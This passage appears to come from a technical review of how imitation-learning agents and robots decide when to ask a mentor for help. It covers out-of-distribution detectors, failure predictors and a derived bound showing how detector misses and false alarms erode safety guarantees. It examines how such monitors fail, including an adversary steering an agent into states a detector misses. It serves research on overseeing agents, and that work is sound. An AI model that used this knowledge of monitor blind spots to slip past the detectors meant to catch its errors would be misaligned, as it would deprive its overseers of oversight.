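Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It barely outperformed the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw game images, possibly because the coin takes up very few pixels, but it did clearly better when applied to the agent's own features. With those features, the agent asked for help throughout the level instead of only at the end, but the researchers found no correlation between when it asked and when the coin appeared.

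An agent that asked questions at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the agent with Deep SVDD. It did significantly better than agents that asked the same number of questions but used their own uncertainty to decide when to ask. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random questions are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough to help. For example, an agent that asks in 10% of steps and spends ten steps near the coin has a 65% chance of asking at least once while it is there.

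To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained two more networks directly on the new levels, solely to decide when the mentor should take over. A real agent could not use this method, because it would need practice in the new environment with the mentor present. Both networks led to far better results than any other method or even the mentor playing alone.

The network that received the game image handed over in 11.4% of steps with the coin and in none without it. The network that received only the first agent's features handed over in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% of steps without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the agent could earn its full reward without recognising it. The image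 classifier that could not tell dogs from cats had the same problem.

The figure of 11.4% also suggests that an agent shouldn't ask for help in every unfamiliar state. A coin in the middle of a level was always new to this agent, so a perfect detector of misplaced coins would have asked for help at every step in which one was present, nearly nine times as often as the better network did. The agent could still run and jump, and needed help only at a few decisive moments.

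### How well random questions do elsewhere

CoinRun could be an unusual case, because the agent had so little reason to notice the coin during training. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated tasks for a robot arm that follows written instructions. In each environment, a novice trained on one set of tasks had to perform different or harder ones, and could hand control to an expert and take it back. Each step under the expert's control reduced the reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step. With α = 0, there is no penalty for help, and with α = 1, a novice that always hands over control gets a total reward of roughly zero. The researchers scored each method over a range of α values.

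No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in advance, again did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Measures based on the novice's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

Deep SVDD outperformed such measures in the earlier CoinRun experiment, probably because the shift was of a different kind. In the benchmark's version of CoinRun, the levels vary in difficulty, so a novice may well be uncertain just before a jump it cannot manage. In the earlier experiment, the agent knew how to jump but was wrong about where to go, and nothing made it uncertain about that. Danesh and colleagues similarly suggest that simple measures are often enough when a shift affects the agent's behaviour more than how its surroundings look. Deep SVDD was also the only out-of-distribution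 detector they tested, so their result does not show how nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis scores would have done.

The benchmark partly solves the problem of choosing a threshold without any unfamiliar states. Image benchmarks avoid this problem by using a separate set of unfamiliar images. Danesh and colleagues trained a weaker version of the novice on only a few of the training tasks. They then simulated deployment with this weaker version as the novice, the real novice as the expert, and the full set of training tasks as the new environment. They used the threshold that performed best in this simulation.

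Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments, although their untuned competitors were only simple rules such as always asking, never asking or tossing a coin at every step. Tuning under the true test conditions improved results only slightly more in most environments. The rehearsal requires an estimate of how badly the novice will perform in the new environment, and the researchers excluded environments where they could not reproduce that level of performance. A demonstration learner could try something similar by training a weaker policy on part of its demonstrations.

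A bigger limitation was that each method could only compare one score with one threshold. When the researchers trained a network on the test tasks to decide when to hand over to the expert, results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, these networks did better with the raw observation than with only the novice's features or action probabilities. This agrees with the CoinRun result that an agent's features may omit information it needs. However, all the experts were simulated, and a human mentor would be slower and less consistent.

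### Robots that decide when to ask

In DAgger, the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. Some later versions, such as HG-DAgger, reduce this work by having a person take over when necessary, but the person has to watch the robot constantly. In others, the robot decides when to ask for help. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several policies on the same data and uses the variation in their actions to make this decision. ThriftyDAgger (2021) combines this measure of novelty with an estimate of risk learned from the robot's own runs, including failed ones.

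In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) observed that the policies in an ensemble often disagreed about when to close or open the gripper, which caused many false alarms in ordinary states. With limited demonstrations, each policy may learn a slightly different moment to grasp.

Another flaw in ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate was that the learned value tended to rise as the robot progressed through the task, whether or not something was about to go wrong. With a fixed threshold, this caused more false alarms at the start and more missed failures towards the end.

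Liu and colleagues also tested MoMaRT, which flags camera images that a generative model reconstructs poorly. It missed many failures because, in precise tasks, success and failure can look almost the same. For example, an image of a part that just missed a tight hole differs by only a few pixels from an image of one that went in.

### Unfamiliarity over a whole run

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) studied the Mahalanobis distance on a robot arm that scoops rice from one bowl into another. An operator watched the arm, took control when it was about to spill, and returned control afterwards. The recorded takeovers were then used as additional demonstrations. A policy trained on 60 ordinary demonstrations moved an average of 41.0 grams in 45 seconds. Another, trained on 20 ordinary demonstrations and 40 takeovers,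 moved an average of 49.2 grams, although its demonstrations took 46% less time in total. Results varied widely across each policy's ten trials, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

The operator alone decided when to take over. The researchers computed the distances afterwards, using the features that each policy derived from camera images and the robot's position. In one trial, a policy trained on only 20 demonstrations moved the spoon outside the target bowl after about 25 seconds and never recovered. Its distance was higher than those of the two better policies from the start, and it peaked at around 160 when the arm got stuck. The best policy's distance stayed below 100 throughout. An operator could have used such a peak as an alarm, but it coincided with the failure and so gave no advance warning.

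The distance had other weaknesses. It jumped when the arm stopped abruptly at the end of a trial and the camera shook. It also hardly distinguished the policy that moved 49.2 grams from the one that moved 41.0. The researchers did not set a distance threshold for raising an alarm, so the experiment gives no miss rate or false alarm rate.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set thresholds and measured errors over whole runs. Their system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful examples and treats failure as a kind of unfamiliarity. It computes a score at each step and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that changes during the task. The researchers chose this threshold using successful runs of the policy itself. Under similar conditions, at most about 5% of successful runs should trigger any alarm. Because this limit applies to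 the whole run, false alarms do not accumulate as a run gets longer.

They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and tested most of them on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To make the conditions unfamiliar, they raised the simulated camera by 10 cm in the middle of a run. On the real robot, they started with a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one.

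The most consistent score came from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector. In effect, this keeps the first part of the density that Glow computes and drops the volume term, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The score ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. Random network distillation, which ranked in the top three in 10, trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. It uses the copying error as the score because the copy is usually poor on inputs unlike the training data. A score based on distance to clusters of training features ranked in the top three in only three comparisons.

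In these experiments, a miss is a failed run without an alarm, and a false alarm is a successful run with one. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. With the best-performing score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to about 48 and 52 percentage points, respectively. If the false alarm rate in simulation was the intended 5%, for example, the miss rate would be about 43%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because nobody knows in advance which score will perform best in a given setting.

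False alarms can also exceed the intended limit when conditions change. When Xu and colleagues applied thresholds from the familiar setting to unfamiliar ones, most scores flagged far too many runs, and some flagged almost every successful run. The robot often succeeded in these conditions, folding the crumpled towel in 58% of runs and cleaning up with the green towel in 52% or 76%, depending on the policy. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but an agent new to a place has no such runs. The researchers add that some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures.

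Policies also failed in familiar conditions. In the most demanding simulated task, assembling a frame from several parts, one policy failed in 23% of runs with the camera in its original position. A perfect detector of new conditions would miss all of those failures and flag all the successful runs with a green towel.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tries to distinguish unfamiliar states that lead to failure from those that don't. Recent policies can often cope with a brief or mild departure from their training data, so the method adds up unfamiliarity over a sliding window. It also checks for high uncertainty about the policy's next actions. A green towel should therefore cause less concern when this uncertainty is low. Like FAIL-Detect, the method needs only a few successful runs for calibration and no examples of failure.

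### How much warning an alarm gives

Xu and colleagues compared the average time from the start of a run to the alarm with the time a successful run takes. Their FAIL-Detect scores mostly raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended, while a rival method, STAC, usually raised it afterwards. STAC checks whether the actions a policy proposes at one step agree with those it proposed a moment before, and it needs 256 proposals at each step. In one test this took 1.45 seconds per step, against about 0.04 seconds for the best FAIL-Detect score. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 14.5 cm during the STAC check and 0.4 cm during the FAIL-Detect one.

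An alarm before the end of a run can still come after the mistake. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came when a part slipped from the gripper, when two arms dropped a hammer, and when a fold failed. As they argue, this is evidence that the score responds to meaningful events, but it also means the alarm alerts the mentor to the dropped hammer and not to the weak grip that preceded it. Such a late alarm is still useful when the robot can try again, as with a badly folded towel, but it can't prevent damage that is irreversible, such as a broken glass.

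Measuring warning time requires knowing when the failure became unavoidable, which is often hard to determine. Liu and colleagues instead had a person watch the robot and intervene when a state looked unsafe, and measured how many time steps separated the monitor's alarms from these interventions. The average gap ranged from 23.5 steps for assembling gears to 89.1 for fitting a nut. This measure treats an alarm 20 steps early the same as one 20 steps late, so it doesn't show how often the alarm would have come in time.

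### Predicting failure directly

Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for wrong actions, so an alternative is to train a model to predict failure directly. This is hard because demonstrations normally contain only successes, and collecting failures can damage the robot or its surroundings.

Liu and colleagues obtained their examples of impending failure from human interventions. In the first round, a person supervised the robot throughout and took over when something looked wrong. The states just before each takeover became the examples. They trained a classifier to recognise these states and a second model to predict how the robot's features would change after each action. During operation, the system simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It signals for help if the predicted states are far from the demonstrations, measured by nearest-neighbour distance, or if it predicts failure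 in at least five of the last ten states.

The researchers then let the robot and its human helper work together for two more rounds and retrained the system after each. They kept the number of interventions consistent across methods. The table compares their system with ThriftyDAgger in the third round. The overlap columns come from a separate test and give the number of time steps that both the monitor and a person marked as failing, divided by the number that at least one of them marked.

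| Task | Success rate, Liu and colleagues | Success rate, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap, Liu and colleagues | Overlap, ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% | 0.279 | 0.153 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.255 | 0.197 |

The combined system has higher success rates on every task, but the overlap is low even in its best case. If the monitor and the person marked equally many time steps in the threading task, an overlap of 0.317 means that the monitor missed slightly more than half of the steps that the person considered unsafe, and that slightly more than half of its flags were false alarms. A robot can still do well with such a monitor, because one flag at roughly the right time may be enough to bring in the human.

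The overlap test also favours Liu and colleagues' system, because its classifier learned from human interventions and the test measures agreement with human interventions. The success rates are better evidence, though they come from a single human helper per task. The comparison did not include asking random questions at the same frequency, a method that had done very well in the video games.

To compare unfamiliarity with predicted failure more directly, the researchers tested the distance score and the classifier separately in the two simulated tasks. The complete system had a higher success rate than either one alone. The distance score detected broad departures from the demonstrations, including some that were not yet failures. The classifier detected small but critical differences in states that looked familiar, such as a part slightly misaligned with its hole.

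In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) collect failures in a simulator instead. They build a visual copy of the robot's workspace from 100 photographs, which takes about 20 minutes. They run the policy there about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, rotating them by up to 30 degrees, or adding noise. About 40% of these runs fail.

At each step, a score h combines three things: whether the camera can see the object, how close the image is to the demonstrations by Mahalanobis distance, and how well the gripper is placed for a grasp. Unfamiliarity is therefore one ingredient of the prediction. A small network adjusts the weights as the task proceeds, since the gripper inevitably hides the object from the camera when it closes. A positive h means that the task can still succeed. Ahmed and Begum then train a second network to estimate the value

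Q(s_t, a_t) = min(h(s_t, a_t), γ Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})),

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, the policy chooses the later actions, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the next three values of h are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. The value of the first step is then −0.162, so the system detects the problem two steps in advance. An ordinary discounted sum of the three values would be about 0.8 and would conceal it, because the good steps would outweigh the bad one.

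When Q approaches zero, TAIL-Safe changes the robot's action in the direction that increases Q most, rather than calling a mentor. Ahmed and Begum report that in two tasks on a real robot arm, policies that had failed when disturbed during a run succeeded consistently with this correction.

The claimed assurance covers only object positions within 5 cm and orientations within 30 degrees of the original ones, and lighting in which the object remains visible. A failure predictor is also a learned model, so it can be wrong in states unlike those it was trained on. If someone puts the cup on a shelf that was never in the simulator, a positive Q is as unreliable as the policy's action.

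Xu and colleagues raise the same concern about classifiers trained on particular failures. Even in the simple task of placing a square part on a peg, they saw the part slip out early, slip out late, land at several different angles, or stay on the table. They also cite an earlier method that collected about 2,000 runs over roughly two hours to get enough failures for its classifier.

Predicting failure directly has therefore worked better where researchers had examples of failure from the same robot and task. FAIL-Detect needs no such examples, but it misjudged roughly a quarter of runs when successes and failures were weighted equally. These results come from different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only rough. A classifier has no examples to learn from when nobody has recorded a given kind of failure, but a distance score may still show that something has changed. This is a good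 reason to use both, as Liu and colleagues do.

### Demonstrated caution in unseen tasks

Language-model agents can also learn cautious behaviour from demonstrations, including when to warn a user before going ahead. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such caution carries over to new tasks. Their agent, a small Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters, learned to use customer-management software through a simulated web browser by imitating the much more capable GPT-5.2.

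In one version of the experiment, the teacher had instructions to act safely, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and giving a warning if an email address was invalid. In the other version, the teacher did the same tasks without these instructions. The researchers then measured imitation error, the difference between the agent's outputs and its teacher's for the same inputs.

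On tasks from training, the errors were similar, at 16.5 with the safe teacher and 15.8 with the other teacher. On unseen tasks, the error rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher but only to 16.9 with the other. The agent learned to do new tasks almost as well as old ones, but it learned less well how to do them safely. A larger model might show a smaller gap.

The same pattern appeared with a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a given target. For targets seen in training, the imitation error was below 1 with every teacher. For new targets, it was 24.8 with a teacher that ignored safety, 144.7 with one that avoided forbidden regions, and 194.2 with one that accounted for disturbances such as gusts of wind.

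Slutzky and colleagues argue that this is partly a property of safety itself. Moving a target by a metre changes the best way to fly to it very little, but may completely change the best safe way if a forbidden region now lies in between. They measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the most that an output can change per unit of change in the input. They prove that, for certain simple control problems, the constant for the mapping from a task to its best controller can be arbitrarily larger when the controller must withstand disturbances. The proof does not show that it is always larger, but it was consistently larger in their numerical tests.

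Local generalisation, the assumption that lets an agent reuse the mentor's action from a nearby state, also depends on a constant of this kind. If the state includes the task and the constant is high, even a small difference between a new task and an old one can make the mentor's earlier action unsafe. The agent would then need a stricter distance threshold to stay as safe, and would have to ask the mentor more often.

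The study did not test a detector, so it does not show whether one would have flagged the unseen tasks. But it does give a reason not to rely on imitation alone to teach an agent when to ask for help, because an agent that learned to ask by copying a careful teacher may not ask in a new task, where it needs help most.

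## How detection errors break the distance-based guarantee

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can learn from a mentor even when some mistakes are irreversible. As the number of steps grows, the total damage it causes and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The proof requires the agent to compute distances between states perfectly, which they liken to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They leave imperfect detectors to future work. Detection errors weaken both guarantees, because the agent can cause damage in unfamiliar states it fails to flag and ask for unnecessary help in familiar states it flags by mistake.

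### The limit with a perfect test

At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent keeps a store of states it has asked about, each with the mentor's answer. It looks for the stored state nearest to the current one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is within distance ε, the agent carries out the proposal. Otherwise the current state counts as unfamiliar, so the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the state and action to the store. The agent also asks the mentor at random steps, on average k times in T steps. Those answers train the learning algorithm but do not enter the store.

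An action's payoff is the chance that it causes no catastrophe at that step. Damage is the expected total payoff that the agent loses by departing from the mentor's actions in the states it meets. The agent loses payoff only when it makes a wrong proposal, one that differs from the mentor's action, in a familiar state, because in unfamiliar states it asks the mentor. Local generalisation limits each such loss to Lε, where L is the most payoff the agent can lose per unit of distance. If the expected number of wrong proposals is at most R, the damage is at most Lε·R.

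Suppose a single number describes the state, the agent acts for T = 1,000,000 steps, and L = 1. Plaut and colleagues then recommend ε = T^(−1/2) = 0.001 and k = T^(3/4), or about 31,600 random queries. Suppose also that the set of policies the mentor might be following has a Littlestone dimension of 10, which means that even the best learner might make 10 mistakes if the mentor corrected it after every step. The mentor answers a random query only about once in 32 steps, so each mistake can lead to about 32 wrong proposals. R is therefore at most 316, and the damage is at most 0.32.

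If the mentor's own actions are always safe, the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe at any point in the million steps is at most 32%. This bound is weak, but it improves as T grows.

### What a miss costs

The following calculation extends the proof by Plaut and colleagues to a fallible detector and does not appear in their paper. Let b be the chance that the detector accepts an unfamiliar state on a step where the proposed action is wrong. Three things can happen on such a step:

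- The state is familiar, and the loss is at most Lε, whether or not the detector flags it.
- The state is unfamiliar and the detector flags it. The agent takes the mentor's action and loses nothing.
- The state is unfamiliar and the detector accepts it. The agent carries out the wrong action, which can cost the whole payoff of 1.

The expected loss on a step with a wrong proposal is therefore at most Lε + b, and the damage over the whole run is at most

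(Lε + b)·R.

R itself does not change. The learning algorithm learns only from the random queries, and the limit on its mistakes holds for any sequence of states, including states the agent reaches because of earlier misses.

In the example, if b is 1%, misses can add as much as 3.2 to the damage, ten times the limit of 0.32 with a perfect test. The limit rises to about 3.5, and because this is greater than 1, it no longer rules out even a certain catastrophe. For misses to add no more than 0.32, b would have to be at most Lε, which is 0.1%. In image benchmarks, by contrast, detectors often miss more than half of the unfamiliar inputs at the usual threshold.

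Longer runs make the problem worse. The table varies only the number of steps, keeping L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 10.

| Steps | Wrong proposals, at most | Damage with a perfect test, at most | Extra damage if b = 1%, at most | Value of b that doubles the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 316 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01% |
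| 10,000,000,000 | 3,162 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.001% |

With a perfect test, a longer run allows a smaller ε, and ε shrinks faster than R grows. But if b is fixed, the second term, b·R, grows with R, so the limit on damage increases indefinitely.

The designer cannot avoid this by choosing other settings. A smaller ε does not change b·R unless it also makes the detector more accurate. More random queries reduce R, which equals the Littlestone dimension times T/k. But under the guarantee, the share of random queries, k/T, must also approach zero, so T/k and b·R grow without limit.

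The same problem affects Plaut and colleagues' main result, which limits how far the agent's total reward can fall below what the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the start. This limit is roughly T times the limit on damage. If each step brings a reward of at most 1, the limit for the agent in the example is about 316,000 with a perfect test and about 3.5 million with b = 1%. The second figure is more than the million that any agent could earn.

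### Why b may exceed the average miss rate

A benchmark measures the share of all unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses, whereas b is the share it misses among steps where the proposed action is wrong. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar states, the detector misses 300 of them, and the policy is wrong in 200. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the detector misses about 60 of those 200, and b is about 30%, the same as the benchmark miss rate. If it misses 150 of them, b is 75%, but the benchmark miss rate would still be 30%.

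The policy and the detector may fail on the same inputs because many detectors compute their scores from the policy's own features. When those features omit something important, the policy chooses the wrong action and the detector does not flag the input as unusual. For example, the features of the game character that ran past the coin apparently did not represent the coin.

*DistAL* (2026) tested how well unfamiliarity scores predict the failures of a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a language model. The best score was a nearest-neighbour distance that used image features from before the language model. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 for predicting which runs would fail and 0.67 for individual time steps. Features that had passed through the language model did much worse, averaging 0.57 for whole runs. On one benchmark their AUROC was 0.31, meaning that successful runs tended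 to look more unfamiliar than failed ones. In the hardest task, the robot grasped the lid of a pen correctly and then let it slip, which is hard to detect in an image.

The figure for single steps is closer to b, because the agent decides at every step whether to ask. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.67 would mean missing about 85% of failing steps at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the corresponding miss rate for whole runs would be 64%. These figures are only a rough guide to b, because failing steps are not exactly wrong proposals in unfamiliar states.

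An average error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of unfamiliar input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on images from a single domain, such as fashion. One detector using the Mahalanobis distance on features from a "teacher" network had an FPR95 of 1.09% for images from other domains and 81.21% for new classes within the same domain. If a test had nine images from other domains for every new-class image from the same domain, the average would be about 9%. But a robot that works in only one kitchen mostly encounters new situations within the same domain.

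Detectors in *MOOD*, however, tended to do better where a network's predictions got worse. For a detector based on cosine distance, AUROC rose by 0.32 for each tenfold increase in the ratio of error on unfamiliar data to error on familiar data, and by 0.60 when the comparison included only settings where predictions had got worse. A robot with a similar detector might catch its worst errors more often than the average suggests. But the relationship explained less than half of the variation in AUROC, and it held between datasets, so it does not show that the detector catches the worst errors within one dataset, as a low b requires.

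The theorem also covers the case where an adversary chooses each state after observing what the agent has done. An adversary who knew which states the detector misses could present them whenever the policy was wrong, and b would be 100%. In the "smooth" version of the theorem, the adversary chooses only a distribution of states, and no group of states can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. If the missed states make up 0.1% of the baseline and σ is 0.01, the adversary could place up to 10% of all steps in them. The 316 wrong proposals make up 0.03% of the steps, so smoothness alone still allows the detector to miss all of them.

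### Why the same miss can happen again

After a miss, the agent doesn't ask the mentor, so it adds nothing to its store. The learning algorithm also learns nothing from that step unless a random query falls on it. If the same state and wrong proposal recur, a detector with a fixed score and threshold accepts the proposal again.

In the example, an agent would meet such a state about 32 times on average before it randomly queried the mentor there. Even that query would not change what the agent does on that step, because in the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues the agent carries out its own proposal and uses the mentor's answer only for learning. Making the agent follow the answer on those steps would be easy, but it would prevent only about 3% of the misses.

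Repeated misses change the distribution of damage even when the average stays the same. Suppose all 316 wrong proposals occur in unfamiliar states and any miss causes a catastrophe. If each proposal has an independent 1% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 96%. Suppose the proposals are instead ten mistakes, each repeated about 32 times, and the detector either catches every repetition of a mistake or misses them all. With the same b of 1%, the chance falls to about 10%.

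The average number of misses is 3.2 in both cases, if the agent can carry on after each one. A robot that breaks a cup at every miss would therefore break 3.2 cups on average in either case, but with repeated misses it would usually break none and occasionally about 32. A short trial would probably not reveal such a fault, because most trials would have no misses.

### False alarms and rare events

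False alarms add queries but cause no damage. A 5% false alarm rate can cause up to 50,000 needless queries in a million steps, which is more than the 31,600 random queries.

If the states in the example lie between 0 and 1 and there are two possible actions, a perfect test would raise at most about 2,300 alarms, a small fraction of the number of false alarms. Wrong proposals can cause at most about 316 of these. When the proposal is right, an alarm adds a state to the store that is more than 0.001 away from every other state stored in this way for the same action. Only 1,000 such states fit between 0 and 1, so the two actions allow at most 2,000 alarms of this kind.

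Random queries take up a smaller share of steps as the run gets longer, but false alarms at a fixed rate do not. In a run of 100 million steps, the agent would make one million random queries and up to five million needless ones because of false alarms. It would never become self-sufficient, which breaks the theorem's other guarantee.

Most alarms are also false when unfamiliar states are rare. The share of alarms that are true, called precision, follows from three numbers, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) sets out for detectors of AI-generated images. If π is the share of steps that are unfamiliar, then

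precision = π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π)(false alarm rate)].

Suppose one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector misses 30% of those steps, with a false alarm rate of 5%. In a million steps, it raises 700 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so about one alarm in 72 is true. A human mentor who rarely finds a real problem may start to answer without looking carefully. The theorem doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the mentor always follows the same policy.

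Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about systems that detect computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) restates it and reports that researchers in that field still have no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

Tests often overstate how many of a detector's flags would be correct in real use, because a far larger share of the test cases are failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector on 165 language-model agent runs, 144 of which had failed. At the settings tested, 97% to 99% of the flagged runs were real failures. One of these settings caught 63.2% of failed runs and flagged 10% of successful ones. With the same error rates, only 25% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

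*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured how much a detector's precision drops when its targets are rare. One detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which 100% and 82% of the items were targets. On a third dataset, in which 10.5% were targets, its precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%, so a designer who knows the error rates and can estimate how rare the targets are can anticipate most of the drop. But an agent's designer rarely has a reliable estimate of how often the agent will meet unfamiliar states.

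A different threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose again that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that misses 30% at a false alarm rate of 5% then has an AUROC of about 0.94, which would be a good result on most benchmarks. Half its alarms would be true if its false alarm rate fell to 0.07% and its miss rate stayed at 30%. But raising the threshold enough to reach that false alarm rate would increase the miss rate to about 85%.

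The designer could instead lower the threshold until the detector missed only 0.1% of unfamiliar states, which is the value of b that doubles the limit on damage in the example. The agent would then ask for help in about 82% of familiar states. To miss only 0.1% with a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.9996. All these figures assume that b equals the overall miss rate, which may be optimistic.

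### When the distance itself is wrong

An agent can compute every distance correctly and still accept a state in which its action is wrong. For example, a robot's policy features might not record how much coffee is in a cup. If the robot has stored a state in which the mentor tilted an empty cup, a state with a full cup in the same position is at distance zero from it. The robot will therefore accept a proposal to tilt the full cup, even when the threshold ε is 0.

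Suppose a false alarm had once led the robot to ask about a full cup. Its store would then contain the same features with two answers, "tilt" and "keep level". The distance test would accept whichever action the learning algorithm proposed, whether the cup was full or empty.

Local generalisation is false in this encoding for any L, because the distance between the two cups is zero and spilling the coffee lowers the payoff. Giving the cups slightly different features hardly helps. If their features are 0.0005 apart and the spill lowers the payoff by 0.5, the assumption holds only if L is at least 1,000. With ε = 0.001, Lε is then 1, so the theorem allows every wrong proposal to lose the full payoff.

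The limit on wrong proposals can also fail, because it requires the mentor's policy to be one that the learning algorithm can choose. A mentor who looks at the coffee follows a policy that no function of these features can reproduce. If the robot handles a cup at every step and one cup in 1,000 is full, it may tilt 1,000 full cups in a million steps, and the number grows in proportion to T.

This differs from a detector failure, in which the features contain the necessary information but the score uses it poorly. An "oracle" like that of Li and colleagues, trained on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign states, helps tell the two failures apart. If it does much better than the detector, a better score could reduce the misses. If the oracle also fails, as it did on some of the materials data, the agent probably needs different features or another sensor. For an agent, the labels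 should record which states need different actions, because two states from different sources may need the same action.

Whether the spill counts as a detection error or a failure of local generalisation depends on the chosen encoding, and Plaut and colleagues need only one encoding that satisfies local generalisation. An encoding that includes the amount of coffee may well do so. The robot's feature distance is then a poor measurement of the true distance, and the spill counts as a miss, which b already covers. If the encoding consists of the policy's features, the detector works perfectly but local generalisation fails, so the bound with b does not apply.

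Even a perfect detector would not be enough without the assumption of local generalisation. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector by using the true labels of 27 foreign datasets. The detector missed some of the wrong predictions of two image networks, because networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. In the theorem, local generalisation limits the harm from such mistakes.

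### Whether real environments are milder

These limits all describe the worst case, and a real agent may do much less damage. It may make far fewer than 316 wrong proposals. With 30 wrong proposals, a b of 1% would add at most 0.3 to the damage. A wrong action in an unfamiliar state may also do little damage, as when a robot sets a cup down slightly off centre. If local generalisation holds, missing a state at a distance of 0.01 from a suitable stored state adds at most 0.01 to the damage in the example, so misses just beyond the threshold matter much less than distant ones.

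*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* reports that, except where the foreign images showed new classes, the networks classified a substantial share of them correctly, so a perfect detector would have rejected many good predictions. A robot may likewise choose the right action in many unfamiliar states, which is a reason to expect many needless questions. The bound already leaves those states out, because R counts only wrong proposals, so the finding lowers the estimate of damage only if it means that the agent makes fewer wrong proposals than R allows.

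Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose share of questions approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even when the states are as ordinary as independent random numbers between 0 and 1, all known to the agent in advance. Their proof divides the interval into many small sections and chooses the right action in each by a coin toss, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Real mentors are surely more consistent, but the example with 316 wrong proposals already assumes a policy that is fairly easy to learn, and a b of 1% still makes that example's limit useless.

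The same paper also shows that if every wrong action is catastrophic, an agent cannot, in general, both avoid catastrophe and become self-sufficient. This remains true even when the states are smooth and the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite VC dimension, which would be easy to learn if mistakes did little harm. Local generalisation rules out this case by limiting the harm from mistakes near known states, but a missed detection can take the agent far from any known state.

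The worst-case objection is therefore strongest for tasks with minor, repairable mistakes, where a designer can measure how often the agent is wrong and how much harm each error does. These measurements can justify using an imperfect detector, but they provide only an estimate for the conditions tested, not the theorem's guarantee. If the number of wrong proposals levelled off at 30, for instance, the limit on damage from misses would stay at 0.3 however long the agent ran, rather than approach zero. The agent in the theorem cannot make these measurements because it never observes its payoffs. It receives only the mentor's answers, and it usually gets none after a miss.

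## What can be guaranteed with an imperfect detector

If a detector accepts even 1% of the unfamiliar states in which the agent's proposed action is wrong, the distance-based limit on damage can become useless. Researchers have proved other guarantees that place weaker requirements on the detector or don't need one. Each changes part of the argument for asking or stopping. That argument depends on the policy being reliable near the demonstrated states, the agent being able to tell when it is not near them, and the agent then having a safe alternative.

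### Capping false alarms

A conformal threshold is a detector threshold that has a proven limit on the probability of a false alarm. To set one, the designer runs the detector on familiar calibration examples not used in training and ranks their scores. Suppose nine calibration runs of a cup-placing robot have peak scores of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.1, and the detector raises an alarm only above 3.1. If the next familiar run is exchangeable with these nine, meaning that every ordering of the ten runs is equally likely, each run has the same chance of having the highest score, so the new run has at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. With n calibration runs and a threshold at the kth lowest score, the limit is 1 − k/(n + 1).

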